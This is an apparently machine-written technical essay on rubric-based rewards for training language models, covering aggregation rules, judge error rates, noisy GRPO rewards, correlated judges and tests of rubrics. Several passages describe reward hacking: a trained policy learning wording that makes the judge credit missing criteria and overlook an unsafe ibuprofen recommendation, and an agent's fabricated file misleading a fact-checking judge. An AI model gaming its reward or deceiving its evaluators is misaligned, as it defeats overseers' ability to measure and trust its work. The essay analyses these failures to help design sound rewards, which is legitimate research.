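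Some rubric criteria make sense only if others are met. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these dependencies as a graph and reduce a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails. A failed strong prerequisite leaves 20% of the credit, and a failed weak one leaves 60%. They prove that this adjustment never raises a criterion's probability above the judge's original score. If c1 were a strong prerequisite for c2, an answer with no bleeding warning could earn at most 0.6 points instead of 3 for its safer alternative.

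However, the graph can break the guarantee that the reward never falls when a positive verdict turns true. In one of their examples, a penalty for omitting a statement of medical uncertainty applies only if the response gives clinical advice. Suppose giving advice earns 1 point and the penalty is 4 points. If a response omits the statement and the verdict on advice turns true, the total falls by 3, which is sensible behavior even though it violates the guarantee.

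Implicit aggregation removes nearly all of these properties. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), each of two judges reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average of their ratings, with more weight on the more confident judge. The reward provably lies between the two ratings. But no formula connects it to the criteria, so it isn't guaranteed to rise when an answer adds the missing dose limit. Gunjal and colleagues still got their best overall results from implicit aggregation, so a reward with more provable properties doesn't necessarily train a better model.

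### Adding facts about what the criteria mean

The analysis treats each criterion as an uninterpreted predicate, so it can't use what the criteria mean. It can't determine whether any text satisfies c1, c2 and c3 together (a longer rubric might demand more than fits in 150 words), whether meeting one criterion implies meeting another, or whether an answer that earns 13/13 is good advice.

Adding an axiom can restore some of the conditions' meaning. An answer can't both warn of bleeding risk (c1) and recommend ibuprofen without warning (c4), so one can require that g₁ and g₄ never both equal 1. This rules out four of the 16 combinations and changes the result of the dominance check. If c1 is true, c4 must be false, and the reward is at least 9/13. Without c1, the reward is still at most 8/13. So c1 does dominate at its present weight, provided that the verdicts obey the axiom.

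Because the judge evaluates each criterion separately, its verdicts can contradict each other. If an answer recommends ibuprofen in its first line and mentions bleeding in its last, the judge might mark both c1 and c4 true, although they can't both be. Software can detect this contradiction without human labels and ask the judge again or discard the response, but it can't tell which verdict is wrong. If the answer is under 150 words and fails c2, it receives 6/13. Correcting c1 alone would lower the reward to 1/13, and correcting c4 alone would raise it to 10/13.

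Axioms also cannot detect an error that leaves the verdicts consistent with one another. For example, crediting c2 when the dose limit is missing is consistent with any verdicts on the other criteria. A rubric author can add axioms only where criteria constrain one another, and in many rubrics few criteria do.

### Solvers that question a black box

Some questions can be settled only with the judge's actual answers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that make a formula true, or prove that none exist, in domains such as arithmetic. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) extends these solvers to formulas that contain an oracle, a component the solver can query but not inspect.

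In one example, the task is to find three prime numbers whose product is 76. The solver starts by treating the primality test as an uninterpreted function and proposes three numbers with the right product, perhaps 1, 4 and 19. It then queries the oracle to check whether each is prime, adds the answers to the formula and tries again. It stops when a proposal agrees with the oracle, as 2, 2 and 19 does, or when the formula has no solutions left. The standard solver CVC4 failed on a version that defined primality inside the formula, while the oracle version was solved in less than a second. On 12 mathematics problems of this kind, the solver Delphi solved nine using oracles, and CVC4 solved five without them.

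With the judge as the oracle, such a solver could prove without any queries that no response failing c1 earns more than 8/13. To prove that some response earns 13/13, it would need to find one and have the judge approve it.

The guarantee assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same input. A judge that samples its verdicts violates this assumption. Storing its first verdict for each response would restore consistency, but any proof would then be about the stored verdicts. Polgreen and colleagues also guarantee that the search will end, but only if the background theory is decidable and the oracle has finitely many possible inputs. There are some 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of up to 200 tokens, so this second guarantee has no practical value.

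Logitext avoids exhaustive search by having a language model write the candidate texts. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for documents such as moderation policies, which combine vague clauses with strict logic. The solver Z3 finds a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the policy. A language model writes a text to match, and further model calls check each clause. If some clauses don't match the combination, the model revises the text for a limited number of rounds before Z3 tries another combination. Logitext leaves the logic to Z3 because language models are poor at enumerating combinations. On these policies, GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could list.

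Applied to a rubric, this method could search for a text that the judge credits with both c1 and c4. Finding one would give developers a concrete example proving that the judge can contradict itself. A failed search would prove very little, because Logitext reports a problem as unsatisfiable once every combination has failed, and a combination may fail only because the writing model didn't produce a suitable text. Logitext's positive and negative answers both depend on the checking model's verdicts.

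### Using one network to specify another

Unlike the methods so far, neural network verification looks inside the network. It translates every neuron into an equation and uses a solver to check whether any input violates a stated property. Stating the property is difficult because nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proposed using a second network as the definition. If g is a network trained to detect stop signs and f is a network that controls a car, the property becomes "if g outputs yes, then f outputs decelerate". A solver can check this for all possible images because f and g are both systems of equations.

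They tested the idea with 2,200 verification tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using networks with at most 105 hidden neurons. One property was that whenever a specialized network recognized a class, the main classifier assigned that class too. The solver proved this for all the traffic-sign classifiers. It found counterexamples for the other two traffic-sign properties, and for every digit task except one that ran out of time. The networks hadn't been trained to satisfy the properties. The researchers thought the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

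A language model has billions of parameters and produces output one token at a time, so this kind of proof is far from feasible for a policy and its judge. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification guarantees for deep networks still often depend on simplified assumptions or a lot of computation.

Another obstacle, besides scale, is that Xie and colleagues' guarantee assumes an adequate specification network. They advise training it on different data from the network under test so that the two don't share errors. In rubric training, the natural specification network is the judge. A proof that the judge approves every output of the policy would not rule out that the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

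### The gap between vectors and concepts

People write requirements about things like cars, patients and warnings, but a neural network receives vectors of numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls this difference the embedding gap. The gap is small for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that verification researchers often use as a test case. Its network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds, so "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges for those inputs.

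Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides the work of bridging the gap into three proofs:

1. The network has some property stated in terms of its input and output vectors.
2. Any network with that property, once connected to the real problem by converting inputs and outputs, has a corresponding property stated in terms of the problem.
3. Any component with that second property makes the whole program safe.

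Her example is a car following another, with a network that controls braking. The third proof uses the laws of motion and assumes nothing about the controller except its braking property. The language *Vehicle* (2024) makes the second step explicit by having users write the requirement in terms of the problem and declare the conversion function. For the car, this function only rescales speed and distance.

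The rubric proofs earlier in this section belong to the third step. We can prove the reward's range and how much a wrong verdict changes it by assuming only that the judge returns true or false. Proving that a high reward means the rubric's criteria are met also requires assuming that the verdicts are correct, and proving that it means the answer is good requires assuming that the rubric is complete as well. Proving the verdicts correct would again require a precise definition of a bleeding warning, this time in terms of vectors.

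Verification researchers often settle for robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should cause only a small change in the output. This is a poor requirement for a judge, because deleting "not" from "do not take ibuprofen" is a small edit that should reverse the verdict. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but that this set usually has no precise definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. For a judge, the set also changes with each training step, because the policy's outputs change.

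Even a completed proof is reliable only if the verifier works correctly. Komendantskaya notes that programming bugs and rounding errors can make verifiers certify false claims, so some verifiers now produce proof certificates that a much simpler program can check.

### FormalJudge and the extraction of facts

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these systems to a rubric reward. It checks whether AI agents follow their instructions. A language model breaks an instruction into simple factual questions and answers them from the agent's record, while ordinary code reads structured data where it can. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and the Z3 solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

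Suppose a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300. The $750 total is within budget, but the flight lands on March 16 and the hotel booking starts on March 15, so the check fails. A judge reading the whole record might easily overlook the one-day difference.

FormalJudge, using judgments from Claude Opus 4.5, was more accurate than the same model judging directly for all seven agents on all three benchmarks. The average gain was about 16 percentage points on general safety, 9 on following constraints and 28 on detecting deception. Zhou and colleagues took the correct labels from a majority vote of three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so accuracy for both FormalJudge and the baselines means agreement with a panel that included the judge.

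It is doubtful that the improvement comes from formal proof, which the paper credits for offering "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic scores". Once the model has extracted the facts, each is a constant in the Dafny program, so checking a formula amounts to evaluating it, which Python can also do. A baseline in which the judge wrote and ran Python checks averaged 74.7% on deception, compared with 93.7% for FormalJudge. The difference probably comes from how the two methods divided up the question and extracted the facts.

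FormalJudge's guarantee holds only if the requirements are complete and every extracted fact is correct. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to incomplete requirements or incorrect facts. Their claim that the design is immune to persuasion is true of the solver, Z3, which receives only the extracted facts and not the agent's explanations. But a language model still extracts some of those facts from a record that the agent helped to write. If a fabricated file leads the model to report that a task was completed, Z3 will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise.

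### Useful bounds or false assurance

The best argument for keeping the structure is that developers can find design mistakes with simple arithmetic and correct them before training. For example, four optional criteria can outweigh an essential one, clipping can remove the incentive to improve a bad answer, and an "all must hold" group makes a single false positive much more valuable. A single overall rating might have the same weaknesses, but nobody could find them by reading the rubric.

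Critics can reply that the bounds are too loose to protect anyone, since a judge that controls 12 of 13 points can give almost any answer a high score. The bounds also limit only the reward, not the GRPO update, which can be as large for a small reward error as for a large one. A proof may also lead people to trust the reward more than its assumptions justify. They may take "This reward is verified" as a claim about medical advice, when the proof covers only arithmetic on a neural network's answers.

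The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The bounds are good evidence about the rules, so they justify choosing explicit aggregation for a reward that developers need to inspect and correct. They don't justify trusting a high score, because they are no evidence about the judge. A wrong verdict on c2 can change the score by at most 3/13, but estimating the damage also requires knowing how often the judge makes that mistake, and on which answers.

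## From judge error rates to reward error

A developer can also estimate the reward error by having people check the judge on a few hundred responses, calculating an error rate for each criterion, and using the aggregation rule to work out how those errors affect the reward. This estimate is usually much smaller than the bounds above, but it is a weaker guarantee because it describes the average and not every response.

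### Error rates in sums and in all-must-pass rules

In a weighted sum, a wrong verdict on criterion k moves the reward by wₖ divided by the total weight. If the judge errs on criterion k in a fraction εₖ of responses, then

average size of the reward error ≤ Σ wₖεₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the judge's error rates on the warfarin rubric are 10% for c1, 20% for c2 and 5% for c4. Code checks c3, so c3 adds nothing to the bound, which is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/13 = 0.10. The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The actual error can be lower, since undeserved credit on one criterion sometimes cancels missed credit on another.

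Independence does affect how often large errors occur. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all three criteria wrong on 0.1% of responses. If they overlap as much as these error rates allow, it gets all three wrong on 5%. The bound is 0.10 in both cases.

Wrongful failures build up faster when an answer must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct answers pass. The share would be 95% if the errors always fell on the same answers and 50% if no two errors fell on the same answer. Requiring every check also makes undeserved passes rare. An answer that should fail one check passes overall only if the judge errs on that check and on none of the other nine. If the judge also wrongly passes 5% of failures and the errors are again independent, this happens about 3% of the time.

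The same arithmetic applies to the grouped warfarin rubric, where c1, c2 and c4 together earn either 12 points or none. If code combines the three verdicts, the group's result can be wrong only when at least one verdict is wrong, which happens on at most 35% of responses. The bound on the average error rises from 0.10 to 12 × 0.35/13, or about 0.32.

### How random errors change learning

To predict what a policy will learn, we have to separate the two kinds of error. Take the simplest case, a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Let ρ⁺ be the judge's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ its false-negative rate, and suppose that errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct. An incorrect response then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One line covers both cases:

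expected proxy reward = ρ⁺ + J × true reward, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that guesses, and negative for a judge that credits incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

Every response's expected reward includes the same ρ⁺, so subtracting the group average in GRPO removes it and leaves J times the difference in true reward. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7, and a correct answer's reward is on average 0.7 higher than an incorrect one's, instead of 1. Learning slows when J is positive, has no direction when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed again but not the direction.

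Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the probability that the policy gives an incorrect answer:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For any positive J, p eventually falls to zero, so noise affects how fast the policy improves but not the final value of p. If training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point, p instead settles at an intermediate value that depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise then makes the final accuracy strictly lower.

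Each judged criterion in a rubric has its own J, which for true-or-false verdicts is what Fan and colleagues call the criterion's gain. Random errors can therefore shift influence from a heavy criterion to a lighter one. A policy with room for only one of the bleeding warning and the safer alternative might then learn to drop the warning, even though J is positive for both.

### Experiments with randomly flipped rewards

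Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python programming problems, which unit tests can grade. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
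|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J. The runs ended after 1,410 steps with the accuracies still far apart, so they can't confirm that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged.

At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The σ in Rad and colleagues' equation explains this better than the late-training predictions they connect it to, since those predictions favor a judge with no false negatives, which did worse here. At the start of training, when 87% of answers are wrong, a judge that never credits a wrong answer gives nearly every response zero, so σ is only 0.19. With a false positive rate of 70%, σ is 0.44, and the equation predicts learning less than half as fast.

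The last row is harder to explain because a J of −0.1 should cause a slow decline, but the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, pushing J down further.

El Mansouri and colleagues did use a KL penalty, and the cost of random flips varied enormously between models. These are their results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

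| Model | No flips | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |

They also corrected the rewards by subtracting ρ⁺ and dividing by J. In the GRPO variant they mostly used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the subtraction cancels out and the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Yet at a J of 0.7, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with error-free rewards. Multiplying by a constant can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Part of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from the flips weakening the reward relative to an unchanged KL penalty, and the penalty may have been too strong even in the error-free run.

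*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and reports similar variation. In one of these studies, Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

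The effect of flips also depends on how they are distributed within groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Judging by J alone, the first should do more harm, since J is 0.7 in that case and 0.8 in the second. The results probably differ from this because many groups contain only correct or only incorrect answers. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the responses tied, so the policy learns nothing from it, but flipping a single reward creates a false difference between them.

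The result that fits the theory worst comes from rewards assigned at random, for which J is zero. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH subset by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the effect largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi list three explanations: the clipping in GRPO may amplify behaviors the model already has, the model may have seen the test problems before, or strong models may improve under almost any reward. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the subset, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so contamination probably explains at least part of the gain.

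Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake a judge makes predicts how training will go better than how often the judge makes it. Random mistakes tend to delay progress, whereas exploitable false positives may stall or ruin training even if they are rare at first. The evidence covers many studies but little variety in models or tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

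### Correlated errors and the margin bound

A rubric with many criteria might seem to protect against judge errors, because mistakes on some criteria should be outvoted by correct verdicts on the rest. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work out when this happens. They consider two responses, one truly better than the other, and treat each criterion as a vote on which it is. Criterion k has an edge μₖ, which is positive if its vote favors the better response on average. The rest of the vote is noise, whether it comes from the judge or from a badly chosen criterion. If w holds the weights, μ the edges and Σ the covariances of the noise, then

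P(the worse response scores higher) ≤ exp[ −(w·μ)² / (2wᵀΣw) ]

The numerator is the squared margin by which the better response should win, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the combined noise. With m equally weighted criteria that share the same edge μ, noise variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the bound becomes

exp[ −(μ²/2σ²) × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. It equals m if the noise is uncorrelated, but it never exceeds 1/ρ. The next table gives the bound for criteria that each vote for the better response 75% of the time (μ = 0.5, with σ² set to 1).

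| Number of criteria | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

These are upper limits, and the real error probabilities may be much lower. But at a correlation of only 0.1, an unlimited number of criteria gives no better guarantee than ten independent ones.

The bound also requires a positive total edge, which a rubric can lack. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one that a model had written from the prompt alone. Shen and colleagues' method splits criteria that too many sample responses meet, then drops redundant criteria and those on which a weaker model's responses score higher. This raised accuracy to 70.0% with equal weights. Weights that discount correlated criteria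 raised it to 73.3%, so most of the gain came from better criteria. Shen and colleagues estimate those weights from how the criteria's scores vary together, which can't distinguish criteria that agree because they track quality from criteria that agree because the judge makes the same mistake on both.

The value of 0.39 in the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For nine judges, the same fraction gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never give more than about 2.6.

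The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

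Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. This matters for the reference rewards that experimenters use to detect reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel has three judges, which would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes at Kohli's correlation.

Kohli's figure applies to different judges answering the same question, but a rubric usually has one judge answer different questions about the same response. That judge's errors could be less correlated, because the questions differ, or more correlated, because a fluent style could mislead it on every question.

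### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

An average error rate gives every response equal weight, but training favors those with high scores. Suppose that out of 100 answers to the warfarin question, 10 meet every criterion and 50 lack only the dose limit. If the judge wrongly credits c2 in a fifth of those 50 and makes no other mistakes, the average reward error is 0.02. But 20 answers now score 13/13, and 10 of them lack the dose limit.

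*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument that judge errors matter most among high-scoring responses. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for a response with a reward of 0.9 is about 3,000 times the multiplier for one with a reward of 0.1. The trained policy almost never writes low-scoring responses, so misranking them has little effect.

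Zhang and colleagues express true quality as a rank from 0 to 1 and derive the average quality of the trained policy. At β = 0.1, their formula gives 0.90 for a proxy that ranks everything correctly. If the proxy reverses the order of the worse half, the average is still 0.90, but if it reverses the better half, the average drops to 0.60. The derivation assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. Judges often violate this assumption by reacting to wording, so the formula doesn't cover cases where a phrase raises the score of a bad answer.

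Their experiments suggest that rubrics are least reliable for ranking the best answers. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and a smaller model apply them, then compared the resulting rankings with GPT-4.1's overall preferences. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as disagreements. Many good answers met the same criteria, so a more accurate judge wouldn't have separated them.

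Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished pairs of excellent answers and added the differences to the rubric. After four rounds, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%. In the medical domain, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% to 31.4%. Drawing the pairs from a more varied set of models gave a higher win rate of 34.4%, even though agreement was slightly lower at 47.9%, so accuracy on excellent answers can't fully explain the gains. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, and the refined rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

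### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

A weighted sum gives the same reward to any two responses with the same total, whichever criteria they met. Rubric Response Theory, which Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, introduce, treats the rubric like an exam and infers how good a response must be to produce its pattern of verdicts. Each criterion has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, and a response of quality z passes it with probability

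P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A criterion with high discrimination separates good responses from poor ones sharply. A small network predicts both parameters from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the method keeps updating it on verdicts from the current policy. The reward is the z that best explains all the verdicts, starting from the assumption that most responses are of middling quality.

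Yazdani and colleagues prove that when criteria differ in these parameters, no fixed set of weights makes the best use of the verdicts at every quality level. Trained with their method, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria across four datasets than with the weighted sum. The method can also pick the most informative criteria for each group of responses, and judging only half the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all of them judged. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores are rubric verdicts, so they can't show whether the policy got better or merely learned to satisfy the judge.

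The method discards the developer's weights. The 5 points assigned to the bleeding warning express how much it matters, while discrimination measures how much its verdict reveals about the other criteria. As with a weighted sum, meeting one more criterion still raises the reward if the other verdicts and the parameters stay the same, but the limit of 5/13 on the error from a wrong c1 verdict no longer applies. The model also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. If a confident tone leads the judge to pass several criteria at once, the model will treat the agreement as evidence of quality.

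### When training changes the responses

All these results assume a fixed distribution of responses, but training changes it. The J formula can accommodate drifting error rates if they are remeasured, but it doesn't cover errors that depend on a response's wording. Rubric Response Theory learns from new verdicts, but without correct labels it can't detect that those verdicts have become less accurate.

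A judge's error rates can change a lot even when no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Zhou, Xu and colleagues in which a model checked answers without a reference solution. As stronger models wrote the answers, the share of wrong answers the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%. At 17%, J is positive only if the checker accepts more than 83% of correct answers.

A policy that is rewarded for the judge's mistakes can increase the average reward error much further. Suppose it learns to write short answers that recommend ibuprofen without a warning, worded so that the judge credits c1 and c2 and overlooks c4. Each answer should receive 1/13 but receives 13/13. The same judge had error rates of 10%, 20% and 5% in the original sample, but the average excess reward has risen from 0.10 to 12/13.

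## Tests of rubrics and judges on fixed outputs

The error rates above describe the judge, but a reward can also be wrong because its criteria are wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers collect responses of known quality, grade them with one rubric and one judge, then change either the rubric or the judge and grade the same responses again. They don't train a model on the scores, so any difference in the results comes from what they changed, apart from some random variation in grading.

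### Changing the rubric and the judge separately

For *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented 12 cloud computing environments, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off, so nobody would know who had read them. The researchers prepared 72 short reports on these environments, 24 correct and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed problem or an invented one. A judge received a report, the environment's inventory and a list of yes-or-no checks, and the report passed only if every answer was yes.

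One rubric had six hand-written checks per environment, and the other had twelve that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the inventory. Both caught every flawed report, but the share of correct reports they passed differed widely. The table gives that share with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge.

| How the judge received the checks | Hand-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
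| One paragraph, with one overall verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, passing at 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Changing the judge made little difference. Across Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports and the generated one passed 0% to 4.2%. Nearly all the generated checks that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to close public access to the payroll folder. A more accurate judge would still fail a report without that recommendation, because the check requires it.

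Longer checklists weren't always stricter. Going from two hand-written checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100% without rejecting any more correct reports. Yet using only the four most important generated checks, just 20.8% of correct reports passed. When every check must pass, one needless requirement is enough to fail a good report. Relaxing that rule helped more than rewording the checks. On a larger set of 108 reports, 5.6% of correct reports passed a shorter generated rubric, and three rounds of rewording didn't change that. Allowing one "no" answer raised the figure to 69.4%.

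The judges did disagree when the rubric left more to their judgment. The researchers asked each judge to rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and counted a report as passing only if it got top marks. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. When asked only for a pass-or-fail verdict, with no checks to apply, every judge passed all the correct reports, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a planted problem.

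A rubric can have high accuracy on an unbalanced test set and still be unusable. The shorter generated rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but also rejected nearly every correct one. Its accuracy is 52% on a balanced set, about the same as guessing, but would be 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed. Test sets made by planting defects are often this unbalanced.

The experiment shows how much a rubric's content matters, but it doesn't show that people write better rubrics than models. The team that wrote the checks by hand had also planted the problems and labelled the reports, while Opus had to guess from the inventory which findings were compulsory. It was also easy for the judges to agree, because all three came from one developer and most of the checks concerned facts stated in a short inventory.

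### The same test on human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two public datasets that people had labelled. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, some with factual errors. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries, some with claims that their sources don't support. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance.

| Rubric | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
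|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checks | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The effect was modest on SummEdits, where the checks rarely required anything that a correct summary lacked. On RAGTruth, ten checks rejected more than half of the good responses. The check against conclusions beyond what the source directly supports failed 21 or 22 of the 40 good answers to questions by itself, depending on the run. A typical rejected answer stated that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. The human annotators accepted this inference, which was the point of the source passages.

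How the checks were presented mattered on RAGTruth, although it had barely mattered for the security reports. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, the share of good responses that passed rose from 41.2% to 75.0%. Asgari and colleagues attribute this to aggregation, because a judge reading the paragraph can overlook one borderline inference in an otherwise faithful answer, whereas the formula fails the answer on a single "no". As with implicit aggregation, nobody can tell from the single verdict which requirement decided it.

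### Dividing the blame among the checks

When an output fails several checks, counting every failure separately would make three checks that catch the same flaw look three times as useful as one. Asgari and colleagues instead divide credit for the output's failure among the checks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the checks one at a time, records how much the result changes with each addition, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

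Let F be the set of checks that the judge answered "no" for one output, and let |F| be their number. For any smaller rubric S made from some of the checks, define

v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one check from F, and 0 otherwise

So v(S) is 1 exactly when the output would fail the rubric S. Each check in F therefore has a Shapley value of 1/|F|, and every other check has a value of zero.

We can prove this by adding all the checks in a random order. Adding a check outside F never changes v, so its share is zero. The value of v stays at 0 until the first check from F arrives, then changes to 1 and stays there, so that first check gets the entire change. All |F| members are equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/|F| on average, and the shares add up to 1.

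A single label per output, for whether it should have passed, is enough to interpret these shares. A check's share in failing a bad output counts as credit, and its share in failing a good one counts as blame. If only one check fails a bad output, that failure is the check's unique catch, and deleting the check would let the output through.

Suppose an answer must pass all four warfarin criteria, with c4 reworded as "does not recommend ibuprofen without warning". One bad answer lacks only the dose limit, so it fails only c2, which gets a full unit of credit and a unique catch. Another bad answer recommends ibuprofen with no warning and no alternative. It fails c1, c2 and c4, which each get a third of a unit of credit. A doctor approves of a third answer, but it runs to 170 words and fails c3, the length limit, which gets a full unit of blame. Deleting c3 would let this good answer pass, and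 both bad answers would still fail. Deleting c2 would let the first bad answer pass, and deleting c1 or c4 alone would change nothing.

The proof works with any judge because, like the bounds on the weighted formula, it takes the verdicts as given. It needs a recorded verdict for every check and one label per output, but no labels for individual checks. The stored verdicts determine how any smaller rubric would have graded the output if the judge's answer to one check doesn't depend on the others in the list. Asgari and colleagues tested this condition by grading the same check in shorter and longer lists. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with up to 3.2% when they ran the same rubric twice.

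A criterion's blame doesn't show whether the rule is bad or the judge applied it wrongly. In the example, the rule for c3 is at fault, because code counts the words perfectly. If a judge had wrongly failed the good answer on c2 instead, c2 would get the same blame even though its wording is fine. A check can also get zero credit just because no labelled output contains the flaw it guards against. The result applies only when all criteria must pass. In a weighted sum, the criteria's contributions don't overlap, so each criterion's Shapley value is just the points it adds or withholds.

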